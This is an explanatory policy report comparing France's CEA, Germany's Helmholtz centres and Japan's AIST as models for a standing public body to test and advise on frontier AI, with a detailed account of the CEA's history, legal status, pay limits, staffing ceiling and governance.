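# France's CEA, Germany's Helmholtz centres and Japan's AIST as models of state science capacity

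## What are the CEA, the Helmholtz centres and AIST?

The CEA in France, the Helmholtz centres in Germany and AIST in Japan are large research organisations that do scientific and technical work for the state without being part of a ministry. Between them they build nuclear warheads, run particle accelerators, monitor volcanoes and keep Japan's measurement standards. The CEA, AIST and each Helmholtz centre are public research establishments, which means they are research bodies with their own legal personality, financed mainly by the state and steered by ministries.

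These institutions are relevant to AI policy because governments now want lasting expertise on frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Several governments have set up AI safety institutes (some call them AI security institutes), which test advanced models and advise on their risks. France, Germany and Japan have decades of experience keeping other kinds of rare technical knowledge in public institutions, and some features of those institutions may suit a permanent body for frontier AI.

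### Three organisations of very different shape

France founded the CEA (Commissariat à l'énergie atomique et aux énergies alternatives) in 1945 to work on atomic energy, and its field has widened a great deal since. The *Rapport d'évaluation du CEA* (2025) by Hcéres, France's research evaluation authority, reports that 39.2% of resources outside the military programmes go to the energy transition, 33.5% to digital technology, 19.7% to basic research and 7.5% to medicine. Nuclear weapons still make up close to half of the CEA's work. Five of its nine centres belong to the military applications division, and the CEA's *Rapport financier 2025* records spending of €3.13 billion on defence programmes and €3.27 billion on civil ones.

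Comparing Helmholtz with the CEA or AIST means comparing a group of laboratories with a single organisation. The Helmholtz Association's *Statutes and Governance* describes a registered association whose members are 18 legally independent research centres. The association has a full-time president, who works out a general strategy with the centres, and a senate of outside members, which recommends priorities to the governments that fund it. The centres keep their own directors. The association took the Helmholtz name in 1995 and its present legal form in 2001, though several centres are much older. An average centre has about 2,600 employees, but some are far smaller. The *Factsheet 2025* (2026) of UFZ, the centre for environmental research in Leipzig, lists 1,241 staff.

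AIST, the National Institute of Advanced Industrial Science and Technology, dates from 2001, when Japan merged a set of state laboratories into one agency. Its oldest part, a geological survey, dates from 1882. AIST's research covers batteries, materials, biotechnology, semiconductors, quantum computing and AI, and it still carries out the geological survey and maintains the national measurement standards. On 31 March 2026 it had 3,082 full-time staff, a figure that leaves out most of the people who work there. A year earlier, 12,322 people worked at AIST, including 2,287 of its own researchers, 3,217 people on temporary contracts and 5,869 visitors from companies, universities and elsewhere.

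The table gives the latest figures for each. For Helmholtz they come from the Helmholtz Association's *Facts and figures 2025* (2025).

| | CEA (France) | Helmholtz centres (Germany) | AIST (Japan) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main work | Nuclear weapons and nuclear energy; other low-carbon energy; digital technology; medical technology; basic research | Energy; earth and environment; health; information; aeronautics, space and transport; matter | Industrial technology; geological survey; measurement standards |
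| Founded | 1945 | Helmholtz name 1995; registered association 2001 | 2001 |
| Staff | 16,950 permanent staff, in full-time equivalents (2025) | 47,650 employees, including doctoral researchers (December 2024) | 3,082 full-time staff (31 March 2026) |
| Money | Resources €6.57 billion, spending €6.40 billion (2025) | Budget €6.19 billion (2024) | Income ¥271.4 billion, spending ¥146.0 billion (year to March 2026) |
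| Who supervises | Ministers for energy, research, industry and defence | Federal and state governments, chiefly the federal research ministry | Minister of economy, trade and industry |
| Figures from | CEA; Hcéres | Helmholtz Association | AIST |

The CEA and Helmholtz figures in the staff row are not directly comparable. The CEA's figure excludes temporary staff and counts two half-time employees as one. Hcéres gives a 2023 headcount of 21,763 for the CEA, including doctoral researchers. The Helmholtz figure is also a headcount, and doctoral researchers make up 15% of it.

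AIST's income for the year also overstates its normal size, because it includes ¥98.8 billion from a supplementary budget for advanced semiconductors and AI, most of which AIST had not yet spent when the year closed. Its budget for the following year is ¥127.4 billion. Its average income without supplementary budgets, the better guide to its normal size, was about ¥121.2 billion for 2022 to 2024, according to *産総研のガバナンス改革について* (2026), a set of AIST slides on its governance.

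### Where a state can keep its experts

A government that needs scientists can place them in roughly four kinds of institution. In a ministry, they are close to decisions and can see secret papers, but they are paid on civil-service grades and compete with other staff for posts. In a university, they have students and freedom, but ministers can't tell them what to work on next week. A state-owned company can pay and trade like a business, but it needs something to sell, and frank advice to ministers is hard to sell. The fourth option is a separate public body that takes orders from the state but runs its own affairs.

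France, Germany and Japan each have some form of research body separate from the state administration. France set up the CEA this way in 1945. Japan kept its laboratories inside the administration until 2001, when AIST became a separate body. Germany divides the work among many Helmholtz centres, which come under different kinds of law, so "public-law" describes them only loosely. UFZ, for instance, is listed in Leipzig's commercial register, as a private firm would be.

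The four options overlap in practice. Since April 2023, AIST has owned a company, AIST Solutions, that works to bring its research to market. Helmholtz centres and universities had 829 jointly appointed professors in 2024, and the CEA runs 38 research units jointly with other institutions, mostly universities and the CNRS, France's largest research organisation. A state that chooses the separate body can therefore still adopt features of the company and university models where it needs them.

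The body is separate because it has legal personality, which means the law treats it as a person distinct from the state. It can own property, owe money, sign contracts, hire people and go to court in its own name. A division of a ministry can do none of this for itself, since its contracts are the state's and its staff are the ministry's.

Most of the evidence for this independence is in routine documents such as annual accounts. Helmholtz-Zentrum Dresden-Rossendorf's *Jahresabschluss zum 31. Dezember 2025 und Lagebericht für das Geschäftsjahr 2025* (2026) includes the centre's own balance sheet and an independent auditor's opinion. The CEA placed about 109,000 orders in 2025, worth €4.51 billion before tax. AIST has land worth ¥107.6 billion on its books. All of them are still subject to public rules. The CEA, for example, must follow public procurement law when it buys.

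### Money, ministers and contracts of employment

These bodies are funded by two main kinds of money. Institutional funding is the recurring grant that the state pays to the body itself, while third-party funds come from contracts, competitive grants and other outside sources. In 2024, institutional funding made up 52% of Helmholtz's budget, third-party funds 36% and special financing the other 12%. The federal government and the German states fund the public grant at a ratio of about nine to one.

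The CEA's defence and civil sides are funded quite differently. In 2025 the state's grant covered 97% of resources on the defence side and 37% on the civil side, where outside income and a fund for dismantling old nuclear sites supplied most of the rest. Hcéres found that, excluding defence and most of the dismantling work, outside income came to €911 million of €2,168 million in 2023, or 42%. AIST's budget for the year from April 2026 implies a share of about 39%. The definitions differ, so the exact ranking means little, but all three seem to depend on outside money for roughly a third to just over two-fifths of their civil research resources.

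Outside income includes public as well as private money. Companies supplied only 16% of the money AIST earned from commissioned research in the year to March 2026, while one state funding agency, NEDO, supplied 44%. The Helmholtz centres earned €200.9 million from cooperation with business in 2024, about 9% of their third-party funds. The CEA's civil side relies more on industry, which provided around half of its outside income on average from 2019 to 2023. A high share of third-party funds can therefore mean that a laboratory serves firms, or only that it is good at winning public money from other agencies.

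A supervising ministry (*tutelle* in French) has legal authority to set a body's objectives, approve its budget or appoint its head. A decree places the CEA under four ministers (French government, 2016). AIST answers only to the minister of economy, trade and industry, who decided its mission for the seven years from April 2025 (AIST, 2025). AIST then writes a plan to match, which the ministry has to approve. The ministry approved the current plan, *国立研究開発法人産業技術総合研究所 第６期中長期計画* (2025), on 31 March 2025 and a change to it on 2 April 2026. In Germany, much of the steering happens centre by centre. The chairman of UFZ's supervisory board, for example, holds the rank of *Ministerialdirigent*, a senior grade in the German ministries.

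Research staff at public bodies can be employed under civil-service law or private law. Under civil-service law, the state appoints an official to a grade, and statute sets the pay, promotion steps and grounds for dismissal. Under private law, employer and employee sign a contract within ordinary labour law and can in principle agree on any salary. Most CEA staff have private-law contracts because the CEA is an EPIC, the French form of public body for industrial and commercial work. AIST's staff stopped being civil servants in 2005.

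### What a standing body for frontier AI would have to do

The first job would be to test new AI models to find out what they can do and how they fail, preferably before their release. That takes engineers whom AI companies would also like to hire, a great deal of computing power, and contracts under which developers hand over unreleased systems. AIST does an older version of this work, since its founding law requires it to set measurement standards and inspect measuring instruments. But a weighing scale changes little between inspections, whereas the testers of a new AI model may have to invent the test as well.

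Such an AI body would also have to brief ministers, often quickly and on questions whose answers are uncertain. The CEA is a fairly direct precedent, because French law requires it to follow scientific, technical and economic developments abroad to inform the government, especially when France negotiates international agreements. The AI body's statute could use the same wording.

A third task is keeping secrets, both the state's own, such as what a model could contribute to a weapon or a cyberattack, and developers' trade secrets. The CEA shows that one organisation can keep state secrets while publishing research in other fields. According to testimony to the Assemblée nationale in its 2015–16 session, the CEA's weapons work follows a classified directive from the prime minister, which the government renews every five years. AIST is a cautionary example because it has acknowledged breaches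 in fiscal 2023 of the Unfair Competition Prevention Act, Japan's law on trade secrets. It receives thousands of visitors a year, which makes it difficult to secure, and in April 2025 it set up a division for research security.

Finally, the body would need to do research good enough that experts want to work there. The other three tasks depend on this, because people who stop doing frontier research soon lose the ability to judge it. The Helmholtz centres have the strongest claim here. They produced 22,030 indexed publications in 2024, and together they ranked 16th in the world in the Nature Index, a count of papers in leading journals. Publishing also conflicts with secrecy, and the conflict would be sharper for an AI body than for most, because ministers could want to keep secret the findings its researchers most want to publish.

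Four features of the CEA, the Helmholtz centres and AIST matter most for these tasks, and they are the ones to compare:

- legal form, which decides what the body can own, sign and be sued for;
- pay freedom, or how far it can depart from government salaries to hire someone it needs;
- ministerial control, from the choice of the head down to the number of posts;
- the mix of mission and open research, meaning how much of the work the state has ordered, and may keep to itself, and how much the researchers choose and publish.

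An institute's legal status does not settle how much control the government keeps over it, and this is most visible over pay. AIST is a separate legal person whose staff are not civil servants, but its pay disclosure, *産業技術総合研究所の役職員の報酬・給与等について（令和７年度）*, explains that the president's monthly salary stays within that of a ministry's top official, as the minister requested. Such an official earns about ¥25.2 million a year, while the document puts the pay of presidents at private companies with 3,000 or more employees at about ¥86.0 million. In France, private-law contracts had not freed the CEA from constraints on pay and staffing. Hcéres advised the state and the CEA to modernise the CEA's pay scale and to loosen its employment ceiling, the maximum number of posts that the budget law lets it fill.

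## How did France's atomic energy commission become a general technology laboratory?

The CEA started with atomic energy and now also works on microchips, batteries, brain imaging and supercomputers. The push for a new field sometimes came from the government and sometimes from the laboratory's own engineers. In other cases, skills developed for nuclear work turned out to have other uses. A body for frontier AI could also broaden its work, because its first task may change within a few years and its staff will have skills that others want.

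### The ordinance of 1945

General de Gaulle's provisional government created the CEA two months after the bombing of Hiroshima. Jean Toutée, a member of the Conseil d'État, which advises the government on law, drafted the founding ordinance. According to the CEA's exhibition text *Pioniere von gestern Wegbereiter von morgen*, the government approved it on 18 October 1945. The published *Ordonnance instituant un Commissariat français à l'énergie atomique* (Journal officiel de la République française, 1945) is dated 30 October, so both dates are in use.

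In the preamble, the government gave two reasons for the unusual design. Atomic research could affect the fate of the country, so the new body had to be very close to the government and under its authority. The government also thought the body could achieve nothing without great freedom of action. The ordinance therefore made the head of government chair of the CEA's governing committee, but let the CEA manage its affairs under private law and keep its accounts as a business would. It also exempted the CEA from three systems of state financial control and provided for a separate one. The drafters borrowed what they could from the texts that had reorganised the Renault car factories. They described the CEA's freedom as quite exceptional in French public law, and added that nobody could cite it as a precedent.

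Two people ran the CEA. The high commissioner, a scientist, directed the research, while the administrator-general, the government's delegate, handled administration and finance. Their roles were divided so that scientists could work better without administrative worries and the state could control how its money was spent. Together they set the terms of industrial projects and advised the government on all atomic questions. Scientists were in a strong position at first because four of the seven members of the CEA's committee had to be people known for their work on atomic energy.

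This balance had ended by 2009. The high commissioner was then an independent adviser and the administrator-general took the decisions, according to the *Rapport d'évaluation du Commissariat à l'énergie atomique* (2009) by AERES, the predecessor of Hcéres.

The CEA's original remit was already broad within the nuclear field. It covered research for science, industry and defence, the search for raw materials, protection against atomic weapons, and industrial-scale power plants. Under a final clause, the CEA was also to take any useful measure that would let France benefit from this branch of science. *La création du Commissariat à l'énergie atomique* (Coutrot, 1981) contrasts the speed of the decision to create the CEA with the slow compromises of normal democratic politics, and notes that later governments of all political persuasions consolidated the result.

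### The state orders a bomb

Frédéric Joliot-Curie, the first high commissioner and an open member of the Communist Party, steered the CEA towards reactors for research and electricity. The prime minister, Georges Bidault, decided to replace him in 1950, when France had to align its policy with NATO's, according to Jean Soissons in a history published by the Académie de l'air et de l'espace (2020). Francis Perrin succeeded him in 1951, and Pierre Guillaumat became administrator-general.

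The CEA's leaders controlled the nuclear programme almost alone in these years. *Political Designs*, a history of the early French reactors, describes how they chose a gas-cooled graphite design. From 1953 the CEA built three such reactors at Marcoule, along with a plant to extract plutonium. The reactors also supplied electricity, in collaboration with the state utility EDF, and the plutonium's military purpose stayed confidential until 1958 (Reflets de la physique, 2018). So the CEA was already building the means to produce plutonium for a bomb before ministers set up a weapons programme.

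At the end of 1954, the prime minister, Pierre Mendès France, created a defence branch inside the CEA under the uninformative name of Bureau d'études générales, or office of general studies. He also asked the CEA for a submarine reactor. A CEA chronology (2025) lists agreements between the armed forces and the CEA in 1955 and 1956, along with new weapons centres at Bruyères-le-Châtel and Vaujours. A secret decree of December 1956 added a committee on military applications, according to CVCE, an archive on European integration. Vaïsse (1992), in *Le choix atomique de la France (1945-1958)*, finds that the decision for a bomb became clearer after the Suez crisis of 1956. In 1958, the office became the military applications division, which still exists.

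The weapons programme was therefore a state order, but the CEA had made that order much easier to give. Pierre Billaud, who joined the weapons office in 1954, says the CEA's unusual autonomy kept its views and work continuous. As an insider, he had reason to think well of the CEA, but a ministry division would probably have found it harder to sustain a ten-year technical project through the Fourth Republic's frequent changes of government.

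### Engineers at Grenoble want their own laboratory

The CEA's move into microelectronics began with a support service. In 1957, its Grenoble centre gathered about 20 researchers into an electronics service for an experimental reactor called Mélusine. They built a clean room and made their first transistors in 1963, and in 1965 they demonstrated an integrated circuit with ten transistors, according to an Hcéres evaluation of the laboratory. In 1967, the service became Leti, the Laboratoire d'électronique et de technologie de l'information.

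Leti, the CEA's electronics laboratory, was created because a handful of electronics specialists pressed the CEA to give their subject its own laboratory, according to *50 ans d'innovation Leti* (2017) in the CEA's own magazine, *Les défis du CEA*. Its first director, Michel Cordelle, used to say that initiatives are acts of indiscipline that succeeded. His successor, Jacques Lacour, came across MOS technology, the type of transistor used in most modern chips, in the United States in 1972. Five years later he founded a company, EFCIS, to make MOS circuits in France, which eventually led to the chipmaker STMicroelectronics.

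Nuclear work continued to lead to civilian technology. In the 1980s, Leti studied building circuits on a thin film of silicon above an insulating layer, because the CEA's weapons designers needed electronics that could withstand radiation. In 1991, Leti researcher Michel Bruel proposed a better method of cutting and bonding these films, which the company Soitec now uses. The same line of work produced chips that need less power. By 2016, a Chinese sports watch contained one for satellite positioning that used under 1.5 milliwatts, compared with about 10 for ordinary circuits. No planner in the 1980s could have justified the military research by its value for sports watches, and the magazine attributes the start of the work to a coincidence of circumstances. A company magazine will dwell on its successes, but AERES also placed Leti among the best microelectronics laboratories in the world.

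### Industry takes over reactors and fuel

The CEA's biggest loss came at the end of the 1960s, when France abandoned the gas-graphite reactor for American light-water technology. CEA designers had spent over fifteen years on a type of reactor that EDF would no longer order. On 3 December 1969, a ministerial decision set up a working group under Cristofini to redefine the CEA's missions. According to the inventory of the Archives nationales, a decree of September 1970 that amended the CEA's founding ordinance originated with this group. The government also appointed a new administrator-general and a new high commissioner, according to a Sénat report from the 1970–71 session.

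In 1976, the CEA moved its fuel business to a new subsidiary, Cogema. That October, the Sénat's finance committee began an inquiry into the CEA, partly because it had diversified and added subsidiaries since 1970. By 2009, Areva was building reactors and reprocessing fuel, EDF was running 58 reactors, and the CEA was doing research for both. The CEA was also Areva's main shareholder, and received a dividend of €85.5 million in 2008.

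The CEA most clearly outlived its first mission when the government decided that industry would build the country's reactors but did not close the laboratories that had designed the earlier ones. These laboratories had staff, equipment and a statute, and they needed other work. Leti already existed, so that decision did not cause the move into electronics, though it must have made such work more welcome.

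### Biology, computing and a new name

Biology was part of the CEA from the beginning. Its founders thought they needed first-rate basic research in physics and chemistry, and also in biology because radiation affects living tissue. Today's medical work builds on that biological research and on the CEA's skill with instruments. The CEA's NeuroSpin centre at Saclay has the world's most powerful magnetic resonance scanner, and Hcéres wants the CEA to remain a world leader in brain imaging.

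Computing also began as a support service and grew into a field of its own. Nuclear scientists need to simulate things they cannot easily test, and CEA staff long treated "scientific computing" mainly as a tool for other people's research. The CEA has now won funding to host an exascale machine, a computer that can do a billion billion calculations a second. All its operational divisions, including the military one, take part in its high-performance computing project. Biology and computing both grew from what nuclear work required, and no single government order explains their growth.

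The government did order the CEA into renewable energy and nanotechnology, but AERES traces that order to Leti's success and the CEA's own initiative, which had shown that it could do more than nuclear work. In 2010 the state added "and alternative energies" to the CEA's official name. That April, the administrator-general, Bernard Bigot, told a government commission on economic growth that deterrence was still the CEA's first priority and that alternative energies now completed its mission. *Compte-rendu d'audition* (Salvador, 2010) records that he used solar power as his example. Thirty years earlier, France had 25 unconnected solar teams, none able to get beyond samples, and the CEA had brought the work together only two years before he spoke.

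The latest change came mainly from the CEA's management. After a review in 2018 and 2019, managers organised the civil work around energy, digital technology and medicine, supported by basic research, and the state wrote these priorities into the CEA's contract for 2021 to 2025. Nuclear energy, no longer listed under its own name, became part of an "integrated" approach to low-carbon energy, which got its own division in 2020. Since January 2023 the CEA has stopped spelling out its initials in public, to get away from an image still tied to its older work.

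### What the evaluators make of it

In 2009, AERES had doubts about the CEA's mix of missions. Most research bodies have one main mission, or two that fit together, but the CEA had several of national importance and very different kinds. AERES found that the overall logic was not entirely obvious, and that the best justification for such a range was good results and a management able to balance the missions.

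By that test, the 2025 Hcéres evaluation, which covers only the CEA's civil work, is mostly favourable. The committee thought the strategy adopted in 2019–2020 gave the CEA's many skills a common framework, in an organisation known for keeping its departments separate. The CEA carries out 47% of the research that companies commission from French public laboratories. It files 650 to 700 patents a year, and its teams have produced 250 start-ups since 1972, with an unusually high ten-year survival rate of 80%.

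The CEA's scientific record is more uneven. Its papers in physics, astrophysics, geosciences, biology and health are cited more than the world average, but those in engineering, chemistry, materials science, and mathematics and computing are cited less. Several of these less-cited fields are among the closest to its technological work. Their lower citation rates may partly reflect the work's purpose, since the CEA has a higher share of papers with industrial co-authors in these fields than five comparable European organisations. Hcéres also judged the CEA's software research good but behind that of Inria, the national institute for digital science, which is the best in France, and found that the two cooperate too little.

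Hcéres's criticism of the CEA's breadth is sharpest on nuclear energy. Some people outside the CEA had read the new strategy as a withdrawal from the field, especially since work on its Astrid prototype reactor had ended in 2019. In 2022, the president set out an energy strategy that required new nuclear skills on a large scale. Hcéres advised the CEA to clarify its commitment to nuclear energy, and urged the CEA and its training institute to promptly draw up an ambitious plan to develop those skills.

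### The Jules Horowitz reactor

The Jules Horowitz reactor at Cadarache, in southern France, is a harder test of whether the CEA has kept its old abilities. This research reactor is meant to expose materials and fuels to radiation in support of present and future power stations, and to make radioactive substances for medicine. Construction began in 2007 and was still unfinished when Hcéres reported in October 2025. In 2023, the state paid an exceptional subsidy of €150 million for the reactor, on top of an ordinary grant of €1,107 million for the activities that Hcéres assessed.

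Hcéres credited the CEA with a great deal of work over five years, under high-level leadership, to put the project right, and asked it to continue with "very high priority". It reserved the highest priority for nuclear safety and security. In the same evaluation, Hcéres counted the design of large instruments and the management of complex projects among the CEA's main strengths. These judgements are compatible because many of the successes it lists from 2019 to 2023 are contributions to shared facilities, such as detectors at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, and an accelerator at Fermilab in the United States. At Cadarache the CEA is in charge of a whole nuclear reactor, and an organisation that rarely builds reactors can lose the skill to manage such a project.

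### Preserved skills or a diluted mission?

The case for diversification is strongest in microelectronics and computing. France now treats both as matters of national independence, and it has a large public laboratory for them because the CEA let a few electronics specialists pursue their own work in the 1960s. Diversification also gave the CEA a reason to exist and money from industry when other organisations took over reactors and fuel.

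The CEA maintained its nuclear skills through the weapons programme, research for EDF's power stations and research on future reactors. Diversification did not do this, because work on chips does not keep reactor designers in practice. Where those skills have weakened, the loss of reactor orders after 1969 and the end of Astrid seem likelier causes than the growth of Leti. The criticism that diversification diluted the CEA is more convincing when applied to its direction. By 2025, people who dealt with the CEA were no longer sure how much priority it gave nuclear energy, which makes it harder to recruit and plan for a nuclear revival.

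Nobody doubts that weapons work belongs in the CEA, and the state has kept ordering and paying for it since the 1950s. Civil nuclear research had no customer as reliable once industry took over the reactors, so its place in the CEA came to depend on each new strategy. A body for frontier AI would face the same pressure to broaden its work. It could probably do so without endangering its testing of advanced models, provided the government commissioned that testing continuously and funded it separately.

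## What does the CEA's legal status free it from, and what does the state still control?

The CEA's current rules still serve the two aims of the 1945 ordinance, closeness to the government and freedom to act. The CEA hires under ordinary labour law and handles its own payments, but the state controls how many people it can employ, how fast their average pay can rise and how much public money it gets. A laboratory head trying to hire someone is likely to run into the state's limits long before labour law becomes a problem.

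### An industrial body in the research code

Most French public establishments fall into two legal types. Administrative establishments provide public services under public law, much as a ministry would. Industrial and commercial establishments (EPICs) do work that resembles a company's, so private law governs their relations with their customers and nearly all their staff. RATP, which runs the Paris metro, is an EPIC.

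The research code divides laboratories in the same way. Its contents list, reproduced in vLex's *Livre III. Les établissements et organismes de recherche*, places energy research under the title on EPICs, and the CNRS and Inria under the title on administrative establishments. The *Code de la recherche* (2024) defines Inria as a public establishment of a scientific and technological character, or EPST. Most of France's academic research bodies are EPSTs, and their permanent researchers are civil servants.

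The Journal officiel's *Décret n° 2016-311 du 17/03/16* (2016), which contains the CEA's detailed rules, calls it a "scientific, technical and industrial" establishment, a slightly different label from that of other EPICs. For practical purposes it is an EPIC, and Insee's *Situation au répertoire Sirene* (2025), an extract from the official business register, lists it as one. The label goes with rules that the government wrote for the CEA alone, on matters from nuclear warheads to the membership of its scientific council. The government can change the CEA's governance fairly easily, because it can amend the decree after consulting the Conseil d'État, without a vote in parliament.

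The table compares the CEA with the civil-service model.

| | CEA (EPIC) | CNRS and Inria (EPST) |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent recruitment | Employment contract, after the CEA's own selection | Competition under civil-service rules |
| Dismissal | Labour law: the employer needs a real and serious reason | Civil-service law: a short list of grounds, such as misconduct or professional inadequacy |
| Pay | Company agreement, within a yearly limit from the ministries | Government pay scale, plus bonuses |
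| Accounting | Business-style accounts, no public accountant | Public accountant, separate from management |
| Contracts | Can sell research and own companies; must follow public procurement law | Largely the same |

The CEA's clearest advantage is in recruitment. It now fills a post in less than three months, according to Hcéres, and it made 4,875 permanent appointments between 2019 and 2023. The CNRS fills most of its permanent research posts through annual competitions. A research bill that the Assemblée nationale adopted in 2020 let civil-service bodies make exceptions by recruiting certain scientists on public-law contracts, but only after an order from the research minister.

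The CEA's power to dismiss staff probably matters less than it seems. Only 1.2% of staff resigned in 2023, and about 6% leave each year for all reasons. Most seem to treat a CEA post as a career, much as they would a civil-service one.

The CEA also has no public accountant. In most French public bodies, this official checks a manager's payment order before releasing the money. At the CEA, the economy minister instead appoints a control mission of four officials from the state's inspection services, who report to the supervising ministers and the budget minister. One of the officials attends board meetings and can speak but not vote.

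An independent commission dating from 1952 also reviews the CEA's largest contracts before signature. In 2025 the CEA sent it 286 contracts worth €2.6 billion and received no unfavourable opinion. The CEA regards this as evidence of good purchasing, though it could also mean that the commission rarely objects. A law of May 2024 relaxed the procedures for purchases connected with nuclear projects. By October 2025 the CEA had used the looser rules for 352 contracts, about 39% by value of everything it had signed since the law took effect.

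### How the CEA sets pay

A company agreement sets out the CEA's pay system. Its pay grid, which is more than 20 years old, gives each position a number of points, each worth a fixed sum in euros. Diplomas weigh heavily in the grid, especially the engineering school a person attended, and affect pay throughout a career. Two engineers doing the same job at 45 may therefore earn different salaries partly because they attended different schools.

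The state does not negotiate these individual salaries. It limits how fast the average can grow, in a yearly procedure with roughly three steps:

1. The supervising ministries set a limit on the growth of average pay for staff already in post.
2. The CEA divides the permitted increase among its staff under the company agreement.
3. An interministerial pay commission questions the CEA's management and gives an opinion on whether the CEA kept to the limit.

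The commission's full name is the Commission interministérielle d'audit salarial du secteur public. Its legal basis is article 6 of a decree of 9 August 1953 on state control of public enterprises, as the economy ministry explained in its 2013 answer to the Assemblée nationale's *Question écrite n° 9882*. The CEA falls under the commission because article 13 of the 2016 decree applies the first six articles of the 1953 decree to it. The 1953 decree also governs the pay of the CEA's head.

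The government created the commission when post-war inflation was high, and it now examines pay at many bodies outside research. According to the finance ministry's 2016 answer to the Assemblée nationale's *Question écrite n° 83249*, the commission examined 79 bodies in 2014, with a combined payroll of about €19 billion. Only 61.3% of them had kept to their pay limits. The commission gives opinions and cannot block a pay rise, so the limits are less strict than they look. But its opinions go to the economy and budget ministers as well as the minister responsible for the body, and a body that overspends on pay will soon need those ministers' goodwill.

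In the early 2020s, the CEA's limit on pay growth was 1.9% for three years running, according to a government reply to the Assemblée nationale. The limit covers both promotions and general rises, and the CEA was using all of it for individual increases, according to the same reply. That left nothing for raising the value of the salary point, which would have increased everyone's pay at once.

The value of the point has become the main grievance. The CFDT union leaflet *Le NON de trop du CEA* (2026) complains that it has not risen for 16 years, while prices have gone up by 30%. The leaflet also criticises a refusal by the supervising ministries and describes a strike at Bruyères-le-Châtel on 19 June 2026 as unprecedented. The CFDT is a party to the dispute, and pay can rise even when the point is frozen. Many employees have moved up the grid since 2010, and Hcéres records general rises in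 2022 and 2023. Still, promotion should reward greater skill or responsibility, and when it also has to make up for inflation, it does neither well.

The CEA has used its limited freedom over pay to raise starting salaries by 11% for non-managerial staff and by 5.7% for managers and engineers. It then had to give catch-up rises to existing staff with the same diplomas so that newcomers would not earn more than them. It still struggles to recruit in some fields where companies pay more, including AI.

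### Why a new grid needs state money

The CEA's management agrees with Hcéres that the present system needs a thorough revision, but staff would accept a new grid only if the state provided extra money.

A pay grid that gave less weight to diplomas would favour people whose skills are scarce or who have outgrown their first qualification. If the total payroll stayed the same, graduates of the best-rewarded schools would lose what the others gained. These graduates have contracts and unions, and many are senior. The usual solution is to raise some salaries and cut none, which permanently increases the payroll.

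The CEA spent €1,775 million on labour in 2025, so a reform that added 3% would cost about €53 million a year. Outside income is a poor source for this because most of it is tied to projects that end. The CEA would also need permission, since a 3% rise on top of normal increases would exceed a limit like the 1.9% of recent years. Ministers would therefore have to raise both the limit and the grant.

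### How the employment ceiling works

Each year, the state also sets one employment ceiling for all the CEA's civil work. The ceiling is measured in full-time posts for a whole year, so someone who works full time for six months counts as half a post.

Permanent staff count towards the CEA's staff ceiling whoever pays for them. The CEA can exclude fixed-term staff only if outside income covers the whole cost of employing them.

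Suppose a company offers to pay for ten engineers on a joint project. If the CEA hires them permanently, all ten count towards its ceiling on posts, although the state pays nothing towards their salaries. They are exempt if they are on fixed-term contracts and the company covers their full cost, but all ten count if the company pays 90% and the state's grant covers the rest. Hcéres found that having to check the funding of each exempt employee places a very heavy administrative burden on the CEA.

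For years the staffing ceiling mattered little because the CEA did not fill all its posts. Unfilled posts fell from about 1.1% of the ceiling in 2018 to below 0.3% in 2023, or from roughly 130 to fewer than 40 on a civil workforce of around 12,000. The gap narrowed because the CEA planned its staffing more closely and a research law passed at the end of 2020 gave it a clearer idea of its future funding. The CEA can now add few posts before it reaches the ceiling.

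The CEA's budget can grow without a similar rise in staff. Its total resources in the 2026 budget are 8.5% higher than in the 2025 budget, though much of the extra spending is on defence. Civil staff numbers rise by 0.04%, or about five people, and the CEA describes this plan as consistent with its staffing ceiling.

A reasonable argument for the ceiling is that a company can end a research contract after three years, but a permanent employee may stay for thirty, and the state will probably have to pay if the CEA cannot find that person other work. The same reasoning supports the exemption for fixed-term staff, since their contracts can end when the money does. But the exemption pushes work with outside funding towards temporary staff. People who test complicated systems get better with experience, and an organisation that has to let them go when a contract ends will lose much of what they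 have learned.

Hcéres recommends a looser exemption from the ceiling for fixed-term staff, but does not propose abolishing the ceiling. It makes this recommendation partly because it was satisfied that the CEA manages these posts very carefully. It warns that without this change, the ceiling may well hold back research with partners in the coming years.

### Four ministries and an 18-member board

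Most French research bodies answer to one or two ministries, as AERES noted in 2009. The CEA answers to four. Its board has 18 members:

- seven represent the state, including the administrator-general, who chairs the board;
- five are outsiders whom the government chooses for their expertise;
- six represent the staff, who elect them.

The state's representatives are a minority on the CEA's board, but the government also appoints the five outside members, so it chooses 12 of the 18 members. The board approves the budget, the annual programme and the general conditions of recruitment and pay. Any of the four supervising ministers can call a board meeting.

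Important decisions are largely settled before they reach the CEA's board. Its outside members told Hcéres that management and the ministries always prepare them together. These members did not consider the board a rubber stamp, and they praised the board papers and management's openness. Hcéres still wanted them to play a larger part in strategy. A board can usefully question plans it did not shape, but an AI body that relied on its board for independence from ministers would need the board to help shape them.

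Other committees control the CEA's work more closely. The Atomic Energy Committee, chaired by the prime minister, turns the government's instructions into more precise directions for the CEA. Its members include the head of the armed forces and the state's budget director. A separate committee with representatives of the energy, research, industry and budget ministers examines major civil investments. A joint committee on nuclear weapons has three members from the defence ministry and three from the CEA, and only the prime minister can overrule its opinion.

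The administrator-general has wide powers to act for the CEA and serves a four-year term, renewable once. The president chooses the administrator-general, but parliament has a role in the appointment. The Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 42* (2022) records a committee hearing and vote on the president's plan to reappoint François Jacq. The administrator-general needs the supervising ministers' agreement to appoint a deputy and the defence minister's agreement to appoint the director of military applications.

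The high commissioner, a scientist, once shared power with the CEA's administrator-general. Since 2023–2024 the high commissioner has been attached to the government's secretariat for defence and national security and no longer advises the CEA's head. The high commissioner still chairs the CEA's scientific council. Hcéres considers this role unsuitable for someone whose job is to advise the government.

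### Three grants and a five-year contract

Apart from defence, dismantling and the international fusion project ITER, the state funds the CEA's work through three grants. The research and energy ministries each provide one, and the defence ministry provides a much smaller one for research with both civil and military uses. Parliament sets the amounts each year.

Hcéres was surprised that the CEA receives three separate grants, because many research bodies with several supervising ministries still receive a single one. It recommended merging them. Separate grants fit poorly with the CEA's years of effort to get its departments to work together. A project on computing for nuclear energy, for example, could qualify for both the research grant and the energy grant, and each ministry might reasonably expect the other to pay. Separate grants do let each ministry see what it is paying for, and a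 merged grant would need another way to protect less fashionable work.

The objectives contract is meant to tie the CEA's funding to a strategy. The 2021–2025 contract covered scientific priorities, nuclear safety, open publication and a change in the CEA's internal culture. Its indicators were detailed enough to include the proportion of employees who had an annual appraisal, which reached 96.5% in 2023. Each CEA director also signs a yearly contract with the administrator-general that must fit the objectives contract.

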